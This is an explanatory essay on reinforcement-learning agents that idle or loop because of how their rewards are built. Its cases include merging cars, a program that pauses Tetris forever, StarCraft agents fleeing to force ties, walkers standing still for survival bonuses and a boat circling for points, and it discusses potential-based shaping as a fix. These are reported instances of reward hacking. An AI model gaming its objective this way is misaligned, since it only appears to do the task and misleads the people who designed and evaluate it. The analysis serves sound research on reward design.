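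Their reward helps explain this. A successful merge earns 10, a crash loses 10, and each step of 0.2 seconds loses 0.02, with a further small penalty for jerky driving. Waiting for all 500 steps therefore costs 10, as much as a crash. In the heaviest traffic, a merge took 25 seconds on average, or 125 steps. The indifference point is then

(10 − 0.02 × 375) / 20 = 12.5%

compared with 83.6% at the junction. A discount factor of 0.99 would raise it to about 40%, which is still within reach of a poor driver. Lubars and colleagues write that they chose the weights partly so that merging would remain the best policy.

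The trained cars crashed in 0.2% to 0.8% of trials in the traffic they had trained on, but they did much worse in unfamiliar traffic. A policy trained on faster traffic crashed in 85.1% of trials in slow traffic, though it never timed out. So a trained car can fail in unfamiliar traffic without idling, which this reward would have penalized heavily.

Lubars and colleagues found excessive caution in a planner that used no learning. They tested hundreds of settings and left those with a merge rate below 100% out of their comparison, noting that most of these were too conservative to merge. This was a sensible way to choose a good planner, but it means that the planner's perfect record in the published results is weak evidence of how often such planners wait forever.

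Lubars and colleagues also guarded against a motionless car when they combined the planner with the trained policy. The planner takes over if the policy's next actions look unsafe or if the policy would stand still while the planner would move. The check for standing still was part of a wider comparison of the two plans, and that comparison greatly improved results in some scenarios. The researchers give the example of a planner that has pushed the policy into an unfamiliar situation, where the car could otherwise get stuck.

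*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) trained a merging car with a 150-second time limit but did not report a time-out rate. The reward is 0 before the car reaches the merging zone and −20 for a crash, so a car that stops on the ramp can keep its return at 0 until time runs out. The average return was about 3 by the end of training. If a successful merge earns that much, the car must succeed in 20 / 23, or 87%, of its attempts to match the average return from stopping, so a car early in training would do better to stop before the merging zone.

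The trained car seems to have avoided this problem. Its return was above zero, and it merged at about 24 metres per second on average. But Poots compares the result with earlier studies only by collision rate, which would also be 0% for a car that never left the ramp. He lists three of the five systems, including his own, at 0%.

#### Almost no crashes, but few merges

Ibork, Won and Das (2026) show in *Z-Merge* how large the difference can be. They count a merge as successful only if the car joins the highway without crashing or stopping. The table compares two of the methods they tested, with 60% of the cars self-driving. One creates gaps between highway cars but doesn't control lane changes, and the other, their own trained system, does both.

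| Method | Collision rate | Successful merges |
|---|---|---|
| Creates gaps only | 0.07% | 59.4% |
| Z-Merge | 2.66% | 93.3% |

The gap-only method's collision rate is almost 40 times lower. But roughly four in ten cars on the ramp failed to merge, and nearly all of them must have stopped, since there were so few collisions. Ibork and colleagues explain that the method slows the highway traffic to make room, but the merging cars then can't use the gaps effectively. The cars therefore stopped because of what the method can control, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they did so to earn a higher reward.

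*Z-Merge* includes a penalty for cars that get stuck on the acceleration lane, where they speed up before joining the highway. The penalty is strongest at the far end. On a 100-metre lane, it is 0.08 halfway along and 1 at the end, before scaling and weighting. On its own, this penalty would favour a car that stops early or creeps towards the end. The reward also penalizes low speed and long queues, which should counter that incentive.

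### Halts with other causes

A car trained to copy recordings of human drivers, a method called imitation learning, can stop and stay stopped even though it has no reward to exploit. In the recordings, a stationary car usually remains stationary a moment later because it is waiting at a light or in a queue. The network can wrongly learn that a speed of zero is itself a reason not to accelerate. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes cars that stopped and then failed to restart for this reason. Changing a crash penalty would not help, because imitation learning doesn't use one.

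A planner can also stop because it finds every path unsafe. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot problem" in work on robots moving through crowds. If a robot's predictions ignore that people will make room for it, a dense crowd can appear to block every route. The planner Lubars and colleagues tested has a similar weakness, because it predicts the traffic without allowing for how other drivers will react to its plan. In their heaviest traffic, the gaps were 3.4 to 9 metres and the cars were 5 metres long, so merging usually required another driver to brake. Better predictions of how others will respond address the cause directly.

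Robotaxis on public roads may stop because of a fallback rule that makes the car halt or request help when it is unsure. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said that its cars treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of these requests caused delays. A car that waits for a reply under such a rule is following its instructions, even if it blocks the street.

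The trained agents in these studies all drove in simulators, so their results can't establish whether any deployed vehicle has idled through reward hacking. Neither can a video of a stationary robotaxi. An investigator would need the car's records, to see whether a learned policy or a fixed rule caused the stop, and the training reward, to see whether it favored stopping over driving on. The investigator would also need to know the training time limit, because a policy that learned to wait in episodes that ended after, say, 100 steps could still wait on the road, where there is no such limit.

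## Games: agents that play for the time limit

In the best-known case of a program that stopped playing to avoid defeat, the program paused a game of Tetris just before losing and never resumed. Murphy built it to play Nintendo Entertainment System games and described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013). He presented the work at SIGBOVIK, a conference held every 1 April. The conference prominently features spoof research, according to Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros*, but Murphy says his results are real.

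### How a program came to pause Tetris

The console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, and a game stores things such as the score, the level and the player's position at fixed places in it. Murphy's program first read a recording of a person playing and looked for groups of bytes whose values generally rose during play. It then treated a rise in a group's value as progress. It compared the bytes in each group in order, so a later byte counted only when the earlier ones were equal. In Super Mario Bros., for example, moving from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1 counts as progress even though the level number falls.

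To choose its moves, the program used an emulator, which is software that reproduces the console and can return to any earlier moment. It kept 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting between about 1 and 13 seconds. It then repeated four steps:

1. Take the first 10 frames (a sixth of a second) of each future as a candidate move.
2. Play each candidate in the emulator, followed by each of the futures.
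3. Compare the memory at the end with the memory at the start, and add up the gains.
4. Make the move with the largest total gain, and replace the worst futures with new ones.

The program used search rather than reinforcement learning. It tried a move, saw what it led to, and rewound. It also adjusted how often it tried certain button sequences, but it did not train a policy over many episodes.

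The program could press the Start button, which pauses the game, because Murphy had used it in his recording to get through the menus. In Tetris, the program stacked the pieces badly, perhaps because placing any piece earns a few points, and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed Start and left the game paused. The game had no time limit, so the pause could last as long as Murphy kept the program running.

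Murphy doesn't analyse the Tetris pause in detail, but he explains a similar one in Bubble Bobble. Some bytes, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep rising while the game is paused, so a paused game probably looks like modest progress. This fits the scoring method, which counted only the futures in which the values rose, so a candidate's score could never be negative. Losing at Tetris therefore brought no penalty when the program chose its next move, but it did end further gains. The program may have paused to keep collecting tiny gains, which would make it less like the car at the junction than it first appears.

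The pause in Bubble Bobble also improved the program's chances, whereas waiting in Tetris could not improve anything because the pieces were already stacked to the top. On its last life in Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds, while it discarded bad futures and generated new ones. It then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

Murphy also had to prevent idling during development. Internal counters rise even when the player does nothing, so the program sometimes gave so much weight to pressing no buttons that all 40 futures consisted of waiting. He limited the weight any sequence could have and kept some futures completely random.

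### StarCraft II and the value of a tie

Reinforcement learning produced a clearer case of playing for the time limit in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, trained agents against the game's easiest built-in opponent. An agent received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and no other reward. If neither side had won after 30 minutes, the game ended in a tie.

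The researchers tried three kinds of neural network and trained each one 100 times with different settings, for 600 million steps per run. None of the agents learned to win a single game. The most successful one avoided constant losses by using an ability of its faction, the Terrans, whose buildings can lift off the ground and move. It moved its buildings out of the enemy's range, which made it hard for the opponent to destroy them all within the 30-minute time limit.

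The rewards explain why this was worth learning. If an agent that fights to the end wins with probability p and otherwise loses, its expected return is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A tie earns 0, so fighting is better only when the agent's chance of winning, p, is above 50%. An agent that never wins gets −1 by fighting, so any tie is an improvement. But a good player would earn close to +1, which is still more than running out the clock earns, so the agent was stuck in a local optimum during learning rather than exploiting a loophole in the reward.

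Vinyals and colleagues also tried a reward that changed throughout the game. They used the score that Blizzard, the game's developer, shows players at the end. This score rises as the player gathers resources and falls when the player loses units or buildings. Most agents trained on it let their starting workers keep mining and built nothing more.

Here too, a more active policy would have earned more. In a smaller task that rewarded only the resources collected, most agents again left the starting workers to mine. Only the best network of one type learned to produce more workers, which uses resources at first but brings in more later. It averaged 3,978 points. The other two types averaged about 3,350 at best, while a novice human player averaged 6,880.

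Later agents learned to win with the same rewards for a win, loss or tie, so the rewards were not the obstacle. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against other versions of itself. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that recordings of human games could help agents get started. An agent that can already win some games has less incentive to play for a tie.

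### Atari games in which zero is a good score

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that agents effectively learn to do nothing in Tennis and Pitfall, two games for the Atari 2600 console. In Tennis, for instance, they don't serve. Random play in these games loses far more points than it gains, so an agent that has just begun exploring scores higher by doing nothing than by doing anything else it has tried.

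*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) gives scores for several agents, each trained on 200 million frames. The two GDI agents are versions of a method Fan helped develop.

| Player | Tennis | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −23.8 | −229.4 |
| Human baseline | −8.3 | 6,463.7 |
| Rainbow (2017) | 0 | 0 |
| IMPALA (2018) | 0.55 | −1.66 |
| LASER (2020) | 12.2 | −0.6 |
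| GDI-I³ (2021) | 24 | 0 |
| GDI-H³ (2021) | 24 | −4.3 |

An agent that never served in Tennis would average exactly 0, but so would one that won and lost equally often. On Pitfall, all five agents finished within five points of zero. They clearly learned to avoid losing points without learning to find treasure, but their scores don't prove that they stood still.

The usual way of comparing agents with people makes the Tennis result look much better than it is. Researchers often rescale scores so that random play is 0% and the human baseline is 100%. On this scale, a score of 0 in Tennis becomes

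(0 + 23.8) / (−8.3 + 23.8) = 153.5%

An agent that never serves appears to be about one and a half times as good as a person, because the human player lost more points than they won. The fault resembles the one in τ-bench, where an agent that returned empty replies outscored a real agent. In Pitfall, the same rescaling gives an idle agent only 3.4%, so the problem is easier to see.

Later agents did better than idling in both games. The GDI agents scored 24 in Tennis, about as far above zero as random play is below it. Agent57, from 2020, beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set, so it must have scored more than 6,463.7 on Pitfall. It used an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which gives an agent a reason to move before it has found any treasure. It also trained on 100 billion frames, equal to 52.7 years of continuous play. Beating the human baseline in Tennis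 is by itself only weak evidence that Agent57 learned to play, since doing nothing also beats that baseline.

These results suggest that the scoring did not favor idling in either game. But the rewards used in training sometimes differed from the game's score. Toromanoff and colleagues note that standard training methods clip each reward to between −1 and 1. In Pitfall, a treasure worth thousands of points then counts for no more than a single small loss. Clipping could therefore make exploration look worse than it is. With clipped rewards, an agent that finds one treasure after two accidents would have done better by standing still.

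Some agents stand still because they haven't discovered how to start the game. In Breakout and many other Atari games, the player has to press a certain button to begin, and sometimes again after losing a life. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents could get stuck for a long time because they did not press it. On screen, this looks the same as an agent that won't serve in Tennis to avoid a loss, but the Breakout agent only needs more exploration.

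### Should an Atari game have a time limit?

The Arcade Learning Environment, the software that researchers use to run these games, includes a time limit because a few games might otherwise never end. Researchers have since used different limits, usually 5 or 30 minutes, and disagree about whether to have one at all.

Toromanoff and colleagues propose replacing the time cap with a rule that ends an episode early only if the agent has received no reward for 5 minutes, with a limit of 100 hours as a practical substitute for infinity. They argue that a cap does not prevent idling, since agents learn to do nothing in Tennis and Pitfall anyway, and that it distorts the scores in other games. In an easy game such as Atlantis, an agent can survive indefinitely, so its score depends mostly on how long it is allowed to play, and a 30-minute cap gives about six times the score of a 5-minute cap. Human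 record holders also played for hours, so comparing them with an agent stopped after 30 minutes is unfair.

Their results for Rainbow show the effect of the cap. The percentages are scaled so that random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%, and they cover the 58 games with a recorded world record.

| Time allowed | Median score | Mean score | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
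| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| No cap | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

Removing the cap raised the mean much more than the median, so most of the benefit came from a few games that the agent could already play well. In a typical game, more time made little difference.

Fan defends the 30-minute cap. He argues that it requires an agent to reach a high score quickly, and that without it some agents would circle forever in games such as Kangaroo. Toromanoff and colleagues found such loops themselves. In Bank Heist, their agent spent its episodes taking the same bonus again and again, and they saw very similar behavior in Kangaroo and three other games.

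Their rule for stuck games would not end these loops if the agent earned a small reward at least once every 5 minutes. One episode could then last 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames, which is more than a tenth of the 200 million frames that both papers use as a standard amount of training. Fan's objection is therefore a good one for training, where a loop wastes experience the agent could have used to learn something else. The case for removing the cap is stronger when comparing finished agents with human records.

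Toromanoff and colleagues seem to be right about idling. A longer time limit discourages waiting only when each step of waiting carries a penalty, as at the junction. An agent that never serves scores 0 after 5 minutes, 30 minutes or 100 hours, so changing the limit alters the length of the episode but gives the agent no new reason to play.

### A tennis player that kept the rally going

In a newer tennis simulation, an agent idles even though it acts constantly. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025) describes an agent that plays complete matches by choosing among ten types of shot. The simulation doesn't model the ball's flight. The type of shot, fatigue and the opponent's skill determine the chances that a shot wins the point, loses it or continues the rally.

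Realistic matches often took 800 to 1,500 steps, so Mohan stopped them at 750 to save time. In early versions, matches frequently reached this cap unfinished. The agent had learned to avoid risk and play what he calls endless defensive loops, hitting shot after shot without trying to finish the point.

An early reward function subtracted 5 for each lost point, and the agent responded with a defensive blocked return 87% of the time. Mohan reduced the penalty to 1. In the final version, winning a point adds 1, with bonuses of 0.3 to 0.8 for winning an important point, a long rally or a point with an aggressive shot. Losing a point through an aggressive error subtracts only 0.8. Each shot that keeps the rally going adds 0.05.

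Mohan made several other changes at once to stop matches from running into the cap. He added a penalty for unfinished matches, changed the probabilities that govern rallies and increased the incentives to finish a point. He also decided unfinished matches by sets, then games, then points, so that every match had a winner. The paper also lists stronger penalties for each step, but these are hard to reconcile with the final reward function, which rewards the agent for continuing a rally.

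Matches became shorter. In 500 matches against an evenly skilled opponent, the final agent won 98.2% and averaged 550 steps per match. Because Mohan changed so many things at once, this result can't show which change worked. The penalty for unfinished matches may have been mostly responsible, or the new shot probabilities may have ended rallies sooner whatever the agent did.

#### The defensive style that remained

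The final agent still played very defensively. Mohan writes that his new reward balanced the agent's choice of shots, but the agent blocked about 94% of returns, more than the 87% he had set out to correct. In rallies, it chose a defensive lob for 60% to 64% of its shots, compared with his rough estimate of 5% to 15% for professionals.

Much of this may simply be good play under the simulation's rules. Before adjustments for fatigue and skill, a blocked return wins the point outright 9% of the time and loses it 6% of the time. An aggressive return wins 20% and loses 18%. Among points that end on the return, blocking therefore wins 60% and attacking 53%. Mohan also points out that the opponent never adapts, so a predictable agent is not at a disadvantage.

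The reward for continuing a rally also favors lobs. A lob wins 6% of the time, loses 5% and continues 89%, so a player who only lobs continues the rally an average of 8.1 times before the point ends. The table compares this with hitting only aggressive shots, which win 16% of the time, lose 15% and continue 69%. It includes the adjustments for aggressive shots but leaves out the other bonuses, fatigue and discounting.

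| Shot used throughout the rally | From winning or losing the point | From continuing the rally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Aggressive shot | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

(The lob's total is rounded from 0.495.) Lobbing earns slightly more per point than attacking, but without the 0.05 per shot, attacking would earn more than three times as much. The table does not prove that lobbing is the best policy, because discounting makes quick points worth more. It does show that a small reward meant to help an agent learn can also reward it for delaying.

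A defensive habit can also persist when it earns very little. A simpler learning algorithm in the same paper chose lobs for 75.5% of its decisions but won only 1 of 100 matches. Its average return was −13.9, compared with about 82 for the final agent under the same rules, so this looks like a failure to learn rather than a successful way of exploiting the reward.

### Walkers that stand still for a bonus

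Simulated walking robots can idle because standing still earns a reward. In several standard tasks, the robot receives a *survival bonus* at every time step until it falls, in addition to a reward for moving forward. The bonus encourages an untrained robot to stay upright long enough to learn to walk.

*Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes a method that makes small random changes to a simple policy, then moves the policy towards the changes that produced higher returns. When the reward included a survival bonus, the method could settle on policies that made the robot stand still for all 1,000 steps of an episode. In the humanoid task, the bonus was 5 points per step, so standing still earned up to 5,000 points. The researchers subtracted the bonus during training and added it back when they reported results,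 to keep their scores comparable with earlier work.

The trap is easy to calculate. Let b be the survival bonus, v the reward per step for moving forward, T the time limit and F the step at which a walking robot falls. Walking earns F(b + v), while standing earns Tb. Standing is therefore better when

F < T × b / (b + v)

Suppose the bonus is 5 per step, forward movement earns 1 per step and the limit is 1,000 steps. To score higher than a robot that never moves, a robot has to walk for more than 833 steps before it falls. If the bonus is only 1, it has to walk for more than 500. A robot that can walk for the whole episode always earns more than one that stands, so the reward still favors walking. As with the tied StarCraft games, the difficulty is getting through the period when the agent is not yet good enough. The hopping robot of Pardo and colleagues, described earlier, also sometimes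 stayed in place to collect its bonus.

Unlike the junction, where a car waits to avoid a crash penalty, the walking tasks have no separate penalty for a fall. A designer who looked only for excessive penalties would find nothing to reduce. But a fall ends the episode, so the robot loses the bonus for every remaining step. At 5 points per step, a robot that falls at step 100 of 1,000 loses 900 bonuses, or 4,500 points. When the agent compares two policies, this loss has the same effect as a 4,500-point penalty for falling.

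A longer time limit discourages waiting at the junction, but it can make standing still the better choice for a robot learning to walk. A standing robot earns more in a longer episode, while a beginner that falls after 300 steps gains nothing from the extra time. With a bonus of 1 per step and a forward reward of 1 per step, the beginner earns 600 by walking. If the limit is 500 steps, standing earns only 500, so the beginner should walk. If the limit is 1,000 steps, standing earns 1,000, so it should stand.

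Removing the bonus solves this problem, because standing then earns nothing and even a few steps forward earn something. But it can create another problem, because a robot that falls then loses only the reward for the distance it could still have covered. Early in training, when the robot is likely to fall soon anyway, it could do best by lunging as far forward as possible, which earns reward immediately but doesn't teach it to keep its balance.

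## Rewards for progress

A progress reward is a small reward that an agent receives at each step for getting closer to its goal. Designers often use one to get an idle agent moving, because even an unsuccessful attempt earns some reward. For the car at the junction, it makes crossing more attractive only if it rewards progress along a stretch of road that the car can't drive without risk.

Suppose the designer adds 0.05 for every metre of a 20-metre crossing. A safe crossing then earns 1.00 more than before, for a return of 1.80. A car that crashes halfway has still earned 0.50 for its 10 metres, so its return is −9.70. Attempts now average

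1.8p − 9.7(1 − p) = 11.5p − 9.7

Waiting still earns −1, which puts the indifference point at 8.7 / 11.5, or 75.7%, down from 83.6%. It depends little on where crashes happen. It would be 76.7% if every crash happened at the near edge of the junction and 74.5% if every crash happened at the far edge.

A higher rate has a larger effect, but it also makes crossing worthwhile for cars that crash more often. At 0.25 per metre, the indifference point is 49.6%, so a car that crashes in half of its attempts earns slightly more by crossing than by waiting. At 0.92 per metre, the indifference point falls to zero, and a car that is certain to crash halfway earns as much as one that waits.

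### Reward for the approach

A designer would probably start the progress reward at the beginning of the road, not at the edge of the junction. If the car starts 60 metres back, the approach adds 3.00 to its return whether it then crosses or stops at the line. A safe crossing now returns 4.80, a crash −6.70 and a wait at the line 2.00. The differences between these returns are unchanged, so the indifference point is still 75.7%.

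(These figures start the 100 steps at the line. If the approach used up 40 of them, crossing would avoid fewer step costs and the indifference point would rise to 79.1%.)

The approach reward gets a parked car to the line, since a car that stays at the starting point gives up 3.00. But it barely discourages creeping. The slow car described earlier, which was 5 metres short of the junction when time ran out, gives up only 0.25. The average return during training could also climb from −1.00 to 2.00 without a single car entering the junction, and a designer who tracks only the return might mistake that for success.

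### Potential-based shaping

Sometimes a designer wants to guide an agent without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of added reward that does this, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, published for an undiscounted or discounted task. The designer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, which gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

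γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At the junction, Φ could be 0.05 times the distance covered. Without discounting, moving a metre forward then adds 0.05 to the reward, and moving a metre backward subtracts 0.05.

The proof takes a few lines. In an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the added rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

to the return. The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The sum is therefore

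γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the task does end, the designer can remove the term by setting Φ to zero in the final state. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the form is necessary. Any other change, except rescaling the whole reward, can lead to a worse policy in some task unless the designer knows more about the task. The plain progress reward at the junction is such a change, which is why it could move the indifference point.

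With discounting, shaping can give a car a negative reward at each step it waits, but this doesn't penalize waiting relative to crossing or crashing. If Φ is 3 at the line and γ is 0.99, a car that waits there receives 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03 at each step, three times the step cost. If the episode starts at the line, however, the discounted total of the added rewards is −3 whether the car waits, crosses or crashes. A car that waits loses part of the 3 points gradually and the rest when the episode ends, while a car that crosses loses them sooner.

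### What shaping can do for an idle agent

Potential-based shaping can't fix idling that is optimal under the original reward. Under the junction reward, a car whose chance of crossing safely never exceeds 80% does best by waiting, and shaping doesn't change that. To stop the idling, the designer has to change the original reward.

Shaping can help with a trap in learning, but only by changing what the agent tries and how quickly it learns. It shifts the average return of every policy, good or bad, by the same −Φ(s₀). A beginner that crosses safely half of the time therefore still averages 3.70 less by crossing than by waiting.

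In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for learners that estimate the value of each action in each state, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose starting estimates include the potential. At the junction, a potential that rises along the crossing therefore makes entering look better than waiting at first. The car keeps trying until enough crashes have lowered its estimates, and these extra attempts give it practice that an idle car doesn't get. If it gets past 83.6%, it goes on crossing. Otherwise the effect of the potential wears off and it learns to wait.

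Shaping helps policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in a different way. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) prove that shaping in these algorithms is equivalent to subtracting a *baseline*, a reference value for each state, from the return. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. A car with a 50% success rate would therefore still drift towards waiting on average. It might escape if the less noisy updates help it improve before it stops attempting. Bottman and Oblomkov studied which of these happens first.

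#### Choosing the potential

The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would get from each state. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) points out that with this potential the best achievable value becomes zero in every state, which would make learning easy. A designer who knew those returns would hardly need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

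In one of the original experiments, an agent on a grid lost 1 point per step, and its attempted moves went the right way at least 80% of the time. Ng and colleagues estimated how many points it would still lose by dividing its distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. A rough estimate can't change the best policy, although a bad one may slow learning.

Canonaco and colleagues get their estimate by solving a simplified version of the task. For a grid of eight rooms, the simplified version contained only the rooms and the connections between them. They also tested the method on three Atari games, one of which, Freeway, resembles the junction task. The player crosses ten lanes of traffic and earns a point for each complete crossing. A collision only throws the player back a few steps, so Freeway has no crash penalty that could make waiting the best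 policy. Shaping suits a task like this because the rewards already favor crossing and the agent only needs to learn how. Across the experiments, simple networks with shaping performed about as well as networks designed for processing images.

### What happens when the clock runs out

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the proof requires the potential Φ to be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a state where it stops only because of a step limit. The same state can keep its usual potential when it comes up in the middle of another episode.

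His counterexample has two goals, one worth a reward of 100 and the other worth nothing. A badly chosen potential is 10 at the valuable goal and 1,000 at the worthless one. From a state with a potential of zero, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for reaching the valuable goal and 1,000γ for reaching the worthless one. It prefers the worthless goal whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10, as almost all discount factors in use are.

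Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step. He explains that this doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the two goals can have the same mismatch in potential. Setting Φ to zero works because the last step then cancels all the shaping reward the agent gained on the way.

At the junction, idling can become the best policy for every driver if the code sets the potential Φ to zero after a crash or an arrival, as it should, but leaves it unchanged when time runs out. In the earlier example of the 60-metre approach, the potential rises by 0.05 per metre and reaches 3.00 at the line. Here there is no discounting, and the 100 steps start at the line.

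| Added reward | Safe crossing | Crash halfway | Wait at the line | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | −10.20 | −1.00 | 83.6% |
| Progress reward, never taken back | 4.80 | −6.70 | 2.00 | 75.7% |
| Shaping, Φ = 0 at every ending | 0.80 | −10.20 | −1.00 | 83.6% |
| Shaping, Φ left at 3.00 on a time-out | 0.80 | −10.20 | 2.00 | None |

In the bottom row, the waiting car keeps 3.00 of reward that every other car loses. Even a flawless crossing earns less than waiting, so a better driver would idle too. Under the original reward, waiting did not earn more than a flawless crossing.

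The correct value of Φ at a time-out also depends on how the code handles the time-out. Grześ's rule, which sets Φ to zero, applies when the code counts no reward after the last step. If the time limit only truncates the task and the agent bootstraps, its estimate of future reward already has the potential subtracted, so Φ must keep its usual value. Setting Φ to zero would then undervalue each time-out at the line by about 3 points.

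#### When the error is harmless

Canonaco and colleagues find that in tasks where the agent only has to reach a goal, leaving the potential in place doesn't change the ranking of policies that reach it within the time limit. This explains why many experiments work without the correction. But the result doesn't protect against idling, because it doesn't cover policies that never reach the goal, such as leaving a car parked.

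They also prove that, in more general tasks, shaping doesn't change which policy is best if the time limit is long enough, γ is below 1 and no reward is negative. The smaller the gap in value between the two best policies, the longer the limit must be. For example, if the gap is 0.1, rewards are at most 1, the potential Φ is at most 4 and γ is 0.99, the limit must exceed about 690 steps. Setting Φ to zero at the end of each episode is much simpler and works with any time limit.

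### Agents that went round in circles

An agent can exploit a progress reward by making the same progress repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal was far away, each lap took the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer and then the same distance back, and only the movement towards the goal affected the progress reward.

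Klassen gives a smaller version with the arithmetic. Each step loses 1 point, each step in the right direction earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward and a step back together earn

(−1 + 3) − 1 = 1

so with no time limit and no discounting, the agent can collect more by going back and forth than it would ever get at the goal. With a potential that rises by 3 at each position, the step back loses the 3 points again. The pair then earns −2, the same as with no added reward.

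A car could use the same trick to idle. Suppose it moves 1 metre per step and receives a reward of 0.05 for each metre forward, with no penalty for reversing. If it spends the 100 steps backing away from the line and driving up to it again, it covers 50 metres forwards and earns 2.50 − 1.00 = 1.50. Crossing at once would have a higher expected reward only if the car succeeded more than 97.4% of the time. A check for low speed would not detect this idling, because the car keeps moving.

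Potential-based shaping would not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game rewards players for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. But the boat could score more by circling the lagoon, timing its laps to hit three targets just as they reappeared, than by completing the course.

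The bicycle circled because of an extra reward added to the task's own reward, so putting that extra reward in potential form removes the incentive to circle. The boat's main reward came from hitting targets. Adding a potential for progress round the course would still leave circling ranked above finishing, because potential-based shaping preserves the order of policies. The designer would first have to make finishing the main reward, and could then use the targets as guidance, for example with a potential that counts how many different targets the boat has hit, so that hitting a reappearing target again would add nothing. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or adding human feedback, which would also change what the agent was trying to maximize.

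### Progress rewards in driving

Researchers in autonomous driving often add guidance to the reward without this protection. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed rewarded ways of driving as well as results, and that another two arguably did. The rewarded behaviors include staying near the center of the lane, passing other vehicles, not changing lanes and steering straight. Each is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

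Knox and colleagues warn that such rewards can speed up learning but lower the best performance the agent can reach. They recommend keeping the true reward separate, adding guidance only by a method that leaves the best policy unchanged, and reporting returns both with and without the added rewards. Designers may be tempted to do otherwise because a reward that arrives only at the end of a long drive gives an untrained agent little to learn from. Delavari and colleagues still list sparse rewards among the open problems in their 2025 review.

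#### Multiplying instead of adding

*CaRL* proposes a simpler reward in which progress along the route is the only thing that earns points. At each step the car receives

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed during that step. Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if the car breaks that rule. A collision or another major infraction ends the episode. T is a final penalty, which is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise.

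A parked car completes none of the route, so RC is zero and the product is zero, however well the car obeys the rules. Adding the terms instead would reward parking. Suppose a car can earn up to 1 point per step for progress and 1 for safety. A parked car earns only the safety point, which gives it 1,000 points over 1,000 steps. A beginner that makes full progress with a safety score of 0.8, but crashes after 300 steps, earns only 540, so it would score higher by parking. If the reward multiplies the two scores at each step, the beginner earns 240 and the parked car earns nothing.

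Multiplying the progress reward by penalty factors doesn't penalize a car for breaking a rule while stationary, because there is no reward to reduce. *CaRL* addresses this by continuing a penalty for several steps, so it can reduce the reward after the car moves off. The factors also can't be zero for rules that an agent is bound to break early in training, such as those on comfort, or it would earn nothing by driving.

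The route is worth 100 points in total, so a car can't collect more by circling. Unlike a shaping reward, these points are never taken back. They are the main reward, and the researchers chose them to match the benchmark's score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. A car that never moves therefore scores zero on the benchmark too.

#### How much a crash costs

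The final penalty has to be small enough that a beginner doesn't score worse by setting off than by staying parked. If the penalty is 1 point, a car that crashes after completing 1% of its route scores the same as a parked car. On the routes in the main test, that is 10 to 20 metres. This is much easier than at the junction, where a beginner needs to succeed more than four times in five to score better than by waiting.

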